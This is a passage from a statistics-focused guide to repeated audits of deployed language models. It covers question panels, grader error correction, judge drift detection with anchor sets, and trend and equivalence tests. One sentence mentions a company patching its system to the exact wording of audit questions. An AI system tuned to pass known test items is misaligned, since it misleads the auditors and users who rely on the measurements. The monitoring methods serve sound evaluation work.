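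An unchanged system also produces some flips, and running the panel twice within one wave shows how many to expect. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Randomness therefore doesn't explain most of the change between the snapshots. McNemar's test might not have detected this change, since it tests only whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other.

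Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because they lengthen the test without helping to detect a decline. They cut one large test almost in half this way and kept most of the flips. This is riskier for a deployed system, because the next update may make it fail a question it has always answered correctly, and a panel without easy questions no longer measures the overall failure rate.

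### More questions or more answers to each

The evaluator can spend a fixed budget on more questions or on more answers to each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between questions, which measures how much their chances of failure differ, and $\mu_w$ the average variance within a question, which comes from the system's inconsistency. With $n$ questions and $R$ answers to each, the variance of the measured failure rate in one wave is

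$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Repetition reduces only the second term. But when the evaluator measures a change on a fixed panel, subtracting one wave from the other cancels out the difficulty of each question. If the system has not changed, the variance of the difference is just $2\mu_w/(nR)$.

In the running example, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.147 and $\mu_w$ is 0.063, which gives these standard errors:

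| Sample in each wave | Failure rate in one wave | Change on a fixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one answer each | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 questions, five answers each | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 2,500 questions, one answer each | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |

Adding questions improves an estimate of the failure rate more than repeating them does. For detecting a change in the rate, five answers to each of 500 questions are as good as one answer to each of 2,500, and the evaluator has far fewer questions to write and check. The two designs are equally good only while each question's chance of failure stays the same. If an update makes some questions easier and others harder, an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the questions tested needs a larger set.

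Studies of real models support both halves of this advice. For estimating the level, Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the least consistent one. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs, so repetition would average out little variation. The models ran at a low temperature, and repetition might help more at higher ones.

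*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions did. If an evaluator treated the scores as independent, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable on a programming test with 164 problems. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang expects larger gains for more similar pairs, which might include a product before and after a minor update.

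Cost also matters for the level. If a new question costs $c_p$ to write and check, and each answer costs $c_g$ to obtain and grade, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of answers per question as

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}.$$

In the running example, if a question costs fifty times as much as an answer, $R^*$ is between 4 and 5. If people grade the answers, a question may cost only twice as much as an answer, and one answer per question is best. Even then, a pilot with two or three answers per question is worthwhile, because the evaluator can't separate the two variances with only one answer per question.

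Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent. In an example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, because the model now always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. The test would also measure the system at a temperature that users of the product may not have.

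### Questions that share a source

When questions share a template or a document, an evaluator can calculate in advance how much precision this costs. If each source supplies $m$ questions and the correlation between questions from the same source is $r$, the variance of the failure rate grows by the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\,r .$$

Dividing the number of questions by $D$ gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. The Bing Chat audit had about 25 answers per template. If $r$ was 0.1, then $D$ was 3.4, and the audit's 1,374 answers were as informative as about 400 independent ones.

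The correlation $r$ varies greatly between kinds of question. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a collection of templates with changeable details. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. For these problems $r$ was 0.74, but for software repair tasks from the same code repository it was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories were as informative as 26 chosen at random.

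This problem is worst when each wave uses a fresh sample of questions. If an evaluator wrote ten new mathematics templates for each wave, the estimated change between waves would have a standard error of 13 points. Keeping the templates and changing only the details would remove much of that error and give some protection against a company that patches its system to handle the exact wording.

Clustered standard errors correct for shared sources only if there are enough sources. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score in 51% of Qiu's draws. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Intervals that used a correlation estimated from separate earlier data came close to 95%. An evaluator can therefore estimate $r$ from the first waves and use that estimate to plan the later ones.

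Questions from the same source can also flip together. One update to a search index could turn all 25 questions about a candidate from pass to fail, and McNemar's test would count that one event as 25 independent flips. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences allows for this, again provided that there are many sources.

### Matching the mix of real use

The mix of questions should stay the same from wave to wave, unless the evaluator wants to measure a change in the mix. Stratification achieves this with a fixed quota for each type of question. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a rate of 50%. With a random sample of 500, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, partly because the share of hard questions varies by chance. With exactly 250 of each type, the standard error is 1.8 points.

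Fixing the mix of problems helps more when the mix would otherwise vary a lot. In one of Qiu's experiments, each draw took all its problems from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

The quotas don't have to match real traffic, because the evaluator can correct for them afterwards. If $w_k$ is the share of real uses that belong to type $k$, and $\hat p_k$ is the measured failure rate on $n_k$ questions of that type, then

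$$\hat F=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat F)=\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}.$$

This lets the evaluator ask more of the rare but important questions. If 5% of users ask how to vote, a proportional sample of 500 contains only 25 such questions, and a measured failure rate of 30% on them has a standard error of 9.2 points. With 100 questions the standard error falls to 4.6 points, and voting questions still count for 5% of the overall rate. Abbas and colleagues also want evaluators to separate results by the severity of the consequences, because a small average loss can be concentrated in the most harmful cases.

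Traffic changes too, so the evaluator must choose which period's weights to use. With the first wave's weights, a change in $\hat F$ reflects the system's performance on a constant mix of questions, while with current weights it also reflects changes in what users ask. Publishing both reveals cases where a model improves on every type of question while users move to harder ones. Outside auditors rarely have access to usage logs, but they can calculate the rate under several plausible sets of weights. If it rises under all of them, the unknown mix is unlikely to be the explanation.

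### When to run the waves

An evaluator can miss a change that starts and ends between two waves. Weekly waves, for example, could have missed the system prompt instruction that made Claude Code worse from 16 to 20 April 2026. More frequent waves date a change more precisely, but on a fixed budget each has fewer questions. A practical compromise is to run waves on a regular schedule and add one whenever a detector raises an alarm. The extra waves should be left out of the long-run average, because the evaluator runs them only when it suspects trouble.

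The time of day and the day of the week could also matter, if servers perform differently under heavy load. The main evidence is a three-month study of GPT-4o by Tschisgale and Wulff, who attributed 20% of the variance in their ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles. The lack of a linear trend in their data ($p = 0.303$) does not by itself show that the rate was stable.

To find the cycles, they used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into regular waves of different frequencies. They then shuffled the series 1,000 times to see how strong each frequency would be by chance, and called a frequency significant if it was stronger in the real series than in 95% of the shuffled ones. They applied this 5% threshold separately at about 88 frequencies, so chance alone would produce four or five significant results on average. They found six, and if the frequencies were independent,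 six or more would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Two of the six, with periods of 5.5 and 7.3 days, are also neighbours, and the method blurs neighbouring frequencies together, so these two are probably one peak.

The peaks only partly match the theory. A daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours and none at 24. They explain the peaks at shorter periods, 8.6 and 9.6 hours, as multiples of the daily frequency shifted by the weekly frequency. There are so many such combinations that a chance peak is fairly likely to fall near one.

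The overall scatter is also evidence against a strong cycle. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 even if the model's performance never changed. The published strengths of the six peaks add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total was 0.0069, and ordinary sampling noise could account for almost all of it. A real cycle of the reported size would have raised the total to about 0.0080, roughly three standard errors higher. A weaker cycle remains possible. A better test would compare the highest peak in the real series with the highest peak in each shuffled series, which allows for the number of frequencies searched.

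No replication appears to have been published. The nearest comparison is *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the average score stayed roughly the same. Five days are too few to test for a weekly cycle, but the result suggests that a lighter load can speed up responses without much effect on quality.

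Evaluators can guard against cycles with little effort. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the questions evenly over at least one full week. Assigning questions to time slots at random also prevents the hardest ones from all falling in the busiest hours. An evaluator who can't spread a wave over a week should at least run every wave at the same hour on the same day of the week, so that a regular cycle affects each wave equally. The measured failure rate may then be slightly wrong for the week as a whole, but the cycle won't look like a change between waves.

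## When the grader changes instead of the system

A careful choice of questions and dates is of little use if the grader changes between waves. Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of true failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the evaluator will on average observe

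$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp).$$

The observed failure rate is the sum of the failures that the grader catches and its false alarms. With a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, these are 8% and 4.5%, so the observed rate is 12.5%. If specificity falls to 90%, the false alarms double and the observed rate rises to 17%, although the system has not changed. A five-point drop in sensitivity would lower the observed rate by only half a point, because failures are rare.

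A grader whose error rates stay constant does much less harm to a study of stability. It multiplies any true change by $Se+Sp-1$, which is 0.75 in the first case, so a true rise from 10% to 14% is measured as a rise from 12.5% to 15.5%. The measured change still has the right direction, and an unchanged system still shows no trend.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Solving the formula for $p$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

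$$\hat p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This correction recovers 10% from either observed rate if the evaluator uses the grader's current specificity. An evaluator who corrects the 17% with the old specificity of 95% gets 16%, which increases the spurious rise from 4.5 points to six.

In practice, the evaluator estimates both error rates from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from those labels in the variance:

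$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right)$$

$n$ is the number of outputs the model grades, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labeled failures and acceptable outputs. With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error in the example is 3.0 percentage points, and most of it comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Labeling 166 acceptable outputs and 34 failures instead would reduce the standard error to 2.6 percentage points.

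If people graded 200 random outputs directly, the standard error would be 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage in real data. They tested seven model graders, usually called judges, on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. A small OpenAI model was accurate enough on an easier test.

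The judge has a bigger advantage in measuring change, but only if the judge and its error rates stay the same between waves. The evaluator can then use one set of labels for both waves, and most of the calibration error cancels out. With 1,000 fresh outputs per wave, an estimated change of zero has a standard error of 2.0 points. Direct human grading of 200 outputs per wave has a standard error of 3.0 points and takes twice as many labels.

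The correction becomes unstable when $Se+Sp-1$ is small, because the grader's verdicts then carry little information. Halving this quantity roughly quadruples the variance of the corrected rate, or more. Too few labels can also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. No correction can help when an insensitive judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a commercial system, and concluded that a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

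A judge may also grade one system more accurately than another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests that assumption on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, $Se+Sp-1$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

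An update can create the same problem, because the judge then has to grade a different model's answers. One remedy is to collect new human labels in every wave. A method called PPI++ starts from the human-measured rate on a small labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on all outputs and on that sample:

$$\hat p=\bar h+\lambda\,(q-q_h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the human-measured rate, $q_h$ is the judge's rate on the same sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight that approaches zero as the judge gets worse. With a poor judge, the result is therefore roughly the human estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

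Fiedler asks researchers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus one, with confidence intervals, separately for each model they compare. Researchers should make a weaker claim if these values differ clearly between models or show that the judge is nearly useless for one of them. The comparison can still be wrong when these values look good. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

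A grader's accuracy is often assumed to be constant across far more data than it was checked on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. The model's specificity was estimated at 96.8% from 94 labelled pairs with three errors, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

### How graders change

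The most obvious change is a new version of the judge, which can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

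A new judge can also change in ways that the average hides. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave judges a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals and distinguished three cases:

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The general level of the scores | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Recalibrate the new judge |
| The order of the outputs | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on strong proposals' weaker rivals and more lenient on the strong ones | Grade everything again, or keep the old judge |
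| The ability to tell outputs apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The Mistral model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read a few of its reports might have missed the fault. For a judge like this, the denominator of the correction formula is near zero.

Editing the grading prompt can have similar effects even when the model stays the same. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt without changing its meaning, the Mistral judge's scores spread out again, though not to their former range. An evaluator should therefore save the exact prompt and treat any edited version as a new grader.

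Human coders, such as those who labelled the Bing Chat answers, may tire or gradually reinterpret the codebook. The drift can be small when an organisation supervises them closely. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scorers became slightly harsher on short English answers over the years, and that drift in all subjects moved students' final scores by less than one point on scales of more than 400. The company sells test-scoring services, so it has an interest in that result, and a small AI audit is unlikely to have comparable supervision. Scoring procedures can also change. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of what pupils know, scorers often discussed difficult writing answers in pairs or groups in 2002, but worked alone in 2007. NCES, the government statistics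 agency that runs the survey, gives this as the main reason agreement between scorers differed so much between those years.

Finally, the reference answers can go out of date while the grader applies them as before. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked at questions whose answers can change over time in five popular factual tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to those questions were outdated. One test still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would be marked wrong. On 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer. These figures are approximate because an automated search supplied the current answers, and human reviewers accepted only about 90% of a sample of them.

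In a repeated audit, an outdated answer key looks like a gradual loss of grader specificity, because more correct answers are marked as failures. The measured failure rate rises for a search assistant that keeps up with the news, while a model with old knowledge appears stable.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a product's scores fall, its developer needs to know whether the product or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes finding out with an anchor set, a collection of stored outputs with fixed human labels. Organisations that score exams commonly check human scorers in a similar way, by mixing expert-scored answers in with the others they score, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*.

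Li's monitor works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchor outputs. The current judge grades them too, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline. A judge that has always been harsher than people therefore causes no alarm.
2. During monitoring, a cheap model grades every new output and the main judge grades a random share of them. The first test looks for a drop in quality on any combination of topic and grading criterion.
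3. After every few new outputs, the main judge also regrades one anchor chosen at random. The second test looks for a change in the gap between judge and human labels, in either direction.
4. If the first test raises an alarm, the monitor waits for a further $W$ outputs, the guard window, to see whether the second test raises one too.
5. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

| Alarms | Verdict |
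|---|---|
| Neither test | No change |
| Anchor test, either alone or no later than $W$ outputs after the system test | The judge changed |
| System test, with no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | The system changed |

Both tests use e-processes, running measures of evidence that an evaluator can check after every output without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

The anchors are stored outputs, so a change in the product cannot affect them, and an anchor alarm points to a change in the judge. A change in the judge affects both tests, and the system test may react first, so the guard window gives the anchor test time to raise its own alarm. In one of Li's runs, the judge became stricter at output 300. The anchor test raised its alarm at output 735 and the system test at 1,098, so the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge.

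Li tested the method on real chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR) that had human ratings. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The judge regraded one of the 200 outputs in the anchor set after every five new outputs. For one change, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. For another, Li kept the model but told it to grade more strictly.

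| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version, attributed to the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, attributed to the judge, $W=50$ | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, attributed to the judge, $W=300$ | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms in unchanged runs, anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms in unchanged runs, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

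The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares recent gaps with the baseline after every new observation. Each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and over hundreds of comparisons a false alarm becomes likely.

The 60 out of 60 result shows that the method can detect a subtle change, but it is a weak test of whether the monitor can tell a grader change from a system change. The new grader version gave higher scores, and the system test reacts only to lower ones, so the monitor was unlikely to attribute the change to the system. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered the scores and triggered false system alarms. With a short guard window, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers.

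In half of those 120 runs, the system had also deteriorated. Li deliberately still counts "the judge changed" as the correct verdict in these runs, because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. But a developer who took the verdict to mean the product was fine would miss a real fault. After any such verdict, the evaluator has to recalibrate the judge and measure the system again.

The anchor test also needs enough data. With 50 anchors and one regrade per 20 outputs, it detected the new judge version in only 4 of 60 runs. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the main judge grade everything. Even so, when only the system had deteriorated, the full set-up identified the deterioration in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and missed it in 17.

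Anchors become less useful as the system's outputs grow less like them. If a new version of the product writes longer and more confident answers, an unchanged judge may miss more of its errors. The anchor test won't detect this, because the anchors are still the old, shorter answers. It also won't detect a change in the judge that affects only how it treats the new kind of answer. Zhang and Yang's results show that anchors can overstate or understate a shift. The shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors and 0.11 on the wider pool, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An evaluator can limit this problem by labelling some current outputs in each wave and adding them to the anchor set.

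Li's test tracks the average gap, which can hide errors that cancel out in pass-or-fail grading. Suppose half the anchors are failures, and a new judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% while its specificity falls from 95% to 85%. It marks 42.5% of the anchors as failures, as before. But on live outputs with a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate rises from 12.5% to 20.5%. Tracking sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the change.

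The human labels are also imperfect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that language models labelled consistently, but on only 60% of those where the models disagreed. A new judge is probably also most likely to differ from the old one on these hard cases. Labels can also go out of date, and a judge whose answers match the current facts would then appear to have drifted.

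### Regrading stored outputs

An evaluator who measures in waves can use a simpler safeguard: storing every output and having the current grader regrade the old ones. Education researchers have done this with human graders for decades. In what NCES calls trend scoring, current scorers regrade answers from an earlier assessment, and the agency compares their scores with the original ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers one such case, in which scorers in 2020 regraded reading answers that nine-year-olds had written for the 2012 assessment.

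With the grader from the start of this section, whose specificity fell from 95% to 90%, an audit in March and June would give these results:

| Outputs | Grader | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 12.5% |
| March | June | 17% |
| June | June | 17% |

The published figures would show a rise of 4.5 points. The middle row shows that the whole rise comes from the grader. This comparison needs no new human labels, but without them the evaluator doesn't know which grader is more accurate or that the true rate is 10%.

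As with a fixed panel of questions, the comparison needs fairly few outputs, because both graders score the same ones. Among 200 March outputs, about nine acceptable ones would change from pass to fail. If none changed the other way, McNemar's statistic would be 9, well above the threshold of 3.84. Running the same judge a second time shows how many changes come from its inconsistency.

When scores are numerical, detecting a change in the grader can take even fewer regraded items. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, but that detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, would take about 100. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the spurious 133-point decline on average, and a single calibration would usually be within 13 points of the correct value.

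Keeping the old judge is a good first precaution, but it may not be possible for long. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. If the evaluator has stored the system's outputs, a new judge can regrade them and its grades can be compared with the old ones, even after the old judge is gone. When the evaluator knows about a replacement in advance, both judges can grade one whole wave.

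When regrading old outputs, the grader should judge a March answer about a candidate or a law by the facts as they stood in March, so the evaluator needs to store the reference answers along with the outputs. Human coders should receive old and new outputs mixed together, without dates, because expecting the system to have improved could bias their grades. Like anchors, regrading is vulnerable to changes in style. If the June answers are written differently from the March ones, the June grader may be more accurate on one set than on the other.

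The way an evaluator selects stored outputs for regrading can make an unchanged grader appear to have changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the usual comparisons mislead when researchers select old responses according to their original scores. Suppose an unchanged but slightly inconsistent grader marks 12.5% of outputs as failures. On a second attempt, it reverses 20% of its fail verdicts and about 3% of its pass verdicts, which leaves the overall rate at 12.5%. An evaluator who regrades 100 outputs originally marked as failures and 100 marked as passes will see about 20 failures become passes and only about three passes become failures. The failure rate in this sample falls from 50% to about 41%, and McNemar's test wrongly indicates a change.

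Weighting the two groups by their real shares brings the estimate back to 12.5%. Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance thresholds may still be wrong after reweighting, so picking the stored outputs at random is safer.

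## Showing that a rate is stable

Suppose an evaluator has the questions and the grader under control and collects six monthly waves of 300 fresh, independent answers each. About 30% of the answers fail in each wave, and the best-fitting straight line through the six rates is exactly flat. This alone does not show that the failure rate stayed the same.

The data are too thin for that. Each rate has a standard error of 2.6 points. If $t$ runs from 0 to 5 months, the standard error of the slope is

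$$SE(b)=\frac{SE_{\text{wave}}}{\sqrt{\sum(t-\bar t)^2}}=\frac{2.65}{\sqrt{17.5}}=0.63\ \text{points a month.}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.24 to +1.24 points a month, so over the five months the true rate could have risen or fallen by up to about 6 points. If it had risen by 6 points, a test for a trend would have missed the rise about half the time.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no change"

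A test can fail to find a change because there was none or because the sample was too small to reveal it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call confusing the two one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% mention that the study may have missed a real effect. Their count is strict, since it treats phrases such as "the groups were similar" as claims of no effect. But none of the articles stated the smallest effect that would matter, and without that a claim of no effect has no clear meaning.

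Tschisgale and Wulff made the same leap when they reported "no systematic drift" in their three-month test of GPT-4o. Their data do support a more specific claim, that any steady drift over the three months was probably smaller than 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1. The spread of their scores implies a standard error of about 0.011 for the total drift, assuming that their correction for correlated errors changed it little. This gives a 90% interval from about −0.03 to +0.01.

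### Tests for different kinds of change

Logistic regression is the usual test for a trend in a failure rate. It models the log-odds of failure as a straight line in time,

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=a+bt,$$

and tests whether $b$ is zero. A chi-square test looks for any differences between the waves, whatever their order. With $x_t$ failures among $n$ answers in each wave and an overall rate $\hat p$, the statistic is

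$$X^2=\sum_t\frac{(x_t-n\hat p)^2}{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With six waves, the chi-squared statistic exceeds 11.07 about one time in twenty if the true rate is constant. A change-point test checks for a step change in the rate. It splits the series at every possible place, compares the average rate before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference, measured in standard errors. Six waves have five possible splits, so a Bonferroni correction raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.58. An evaluator who already knows the date of an update can test that one split against 1.96.

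Each of these series triggers one test and passes the other two:

| Failures among 300 answers in each wave | Trend test (threshold 1.96) | Chi-square test (11.07) | Change-point test (2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise: 80, 84, 88, 92, 97, 101 | **2.23** | 4.96 | 1.95 |
| Temporary rise: 82, 85, 112, 108, 86, 81 | −0.09 | **15.04** | 1.91 |
| Late step: 88, 86, 90, 87, 89, 112 | 1.89 | 7.68 | **2.74** |

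The chi-square test misses the slow rise because it checks for any kind of difference among the waves, which makes it less sensitive to any particular pattern. The trend test misses the temporary rise because the increase and the decrease cancel out. Running all three tests at the 5% level carries up to a 15% risk of a false alarm, so it is better to choose the main test beforehand. A trend test suits a search assistant whose sources slowly go out of date, and a change-point test suits a model that the company replaces every few months.

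Something like the temporary rise may have happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used votes on pairs of models with fixed versions to track how often the stronger model won. From May 2023 to August 2024, the trend was 0.13 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Month by month, however, the stronger model's share of wins fell to 9.4 points below its starting level and later settled between 4 and 6 points below it. The fall had little influence on the fitted trend because it came in the early months, which supplied few of the votes. It also involved only a few early models and may partly be noise. For 2024 alone, the slope was 0.00, and the researchers reported an interval that allowed for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over 7.4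 months.

A large, sudden change can be detected with very little data. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and eight in June, all with the same GPT-4o snapshot as the evaluator. A measure of the evaluator's influence on a self-adapting agent averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this change to a silent update. A fault in the test software could also produce identical zeros, although the researchers checked that the protocol and the snapshot name were the same.

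### When waves vary by more than chance

These tests assume that if the failure rate is unchanged, the waves differ only by sampling noise. But a real system's failure rate may also vary from month to month without any lasting trend. In the Arena study, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose over time. The standard error of that trend was 0.07 points a month when the researchers allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair, and 0.18 when they also allowed for shocks that affected all votes in the same week. In the six-wave example, monthly shocks with a standard deviation of 2 points would raise the standard error of the slope from 0.63 to 0.79.

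When a shock lasts, one bad month makes the next more likely to be bad. The errors are then autocorrelated, and a short run of bad months can look like a trend. The Newey–West method keeps the fitted line and adjusts its standard error to account for the autocorrelation. The Prais–Winsten method estimates the autocorrelation, transforms the data to remove it, and refits the line.

Six waves are too few for either method to work well. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series of 6 to 100 points with a possible break in the middle. Every method underestimated the autocorrelation, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. For series of fewer than 12 points, they preferred ordinary regression with no correction. The Durbin–Watson test, a common check for autocorrelation, was unreliable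 unless the series was long and the autocorrelation strong. Their simulations used continuous outcomes and a more complicated model than a single slope, so the cut-off of 12 may not apply exactly here.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by collecting the same 1,800 answers at ten a day for 180 days. This schedule estimates the slope about as precisely as before and provides enough points to estimate how long shocks last. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* found little difference between the common corrections for autocorrelation once a series had more than 100 points.

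Unit-root tests, which econometricians use to check whether a series is stationary, are a poor fit here. A test such as Dickey–Fuller starts from the assumption that shocks never fade, so that the series wanders without returning to any level. If the data contradict this, the analyst calls the series stationary. Six waves provide only five month-to-month changes. Sampling noise also biases the test toward calling the series stationary, because an unusually high measured rate tends to be followed by a lower one even while the true rate is drifting. One common version of the test allows for a trend, so it could classify a steady rise from 27% to 34% as stationary around a rising line.

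### Equivalence testing

To show that a rate is stable, the evaluator has to reverse the question and start by assuming that it is not. An equivalence test does this with an equivalence margin $\delta$, which here is a tolerance for the monthly slope. The assumption to disprove is that the slope is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests check the two directions:

$$\frac{\hat b+\delta}{SE(b)}>1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\delta-\hat b}{SE(b)}>1.645.$$

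If both hold, the evaluator can declare the slope negligible with at most a 5% risk of being wrong to do so. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. Running two tests needs no correction because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the true slope cannot be beyond both limits at once.

*Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes equivalence testing as moving the burden of proof. An auditor who grades few answers is likely to find "no change" with an ordinary test, but is unlikely to be able to claim stability with an equivalence test. *Estimating equivalence with quantile regression* (2011) notes that regulators often prefer equivalence tests as a precaution against environmental harm.

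If the margin in the example is half a point a month, the test fails to show stability even though the estimated slope is exactly zero, because the slope's 90% interval is ±1.04 points a month. More powerful tests exist, including one in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), but with these data that test would show stability only about 7% of the time when the rate is truly constant.

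For an 80% chance of certifying a truly constant rate, each wave needs

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2\sum(t-\bar t)^2}=\frac{0.21\times 8.56}{0.005^2\times 17.5}\approx 4{,}100$$

answers. The larger the sample, the smaller the drift that the evaluator can detect or rule out:

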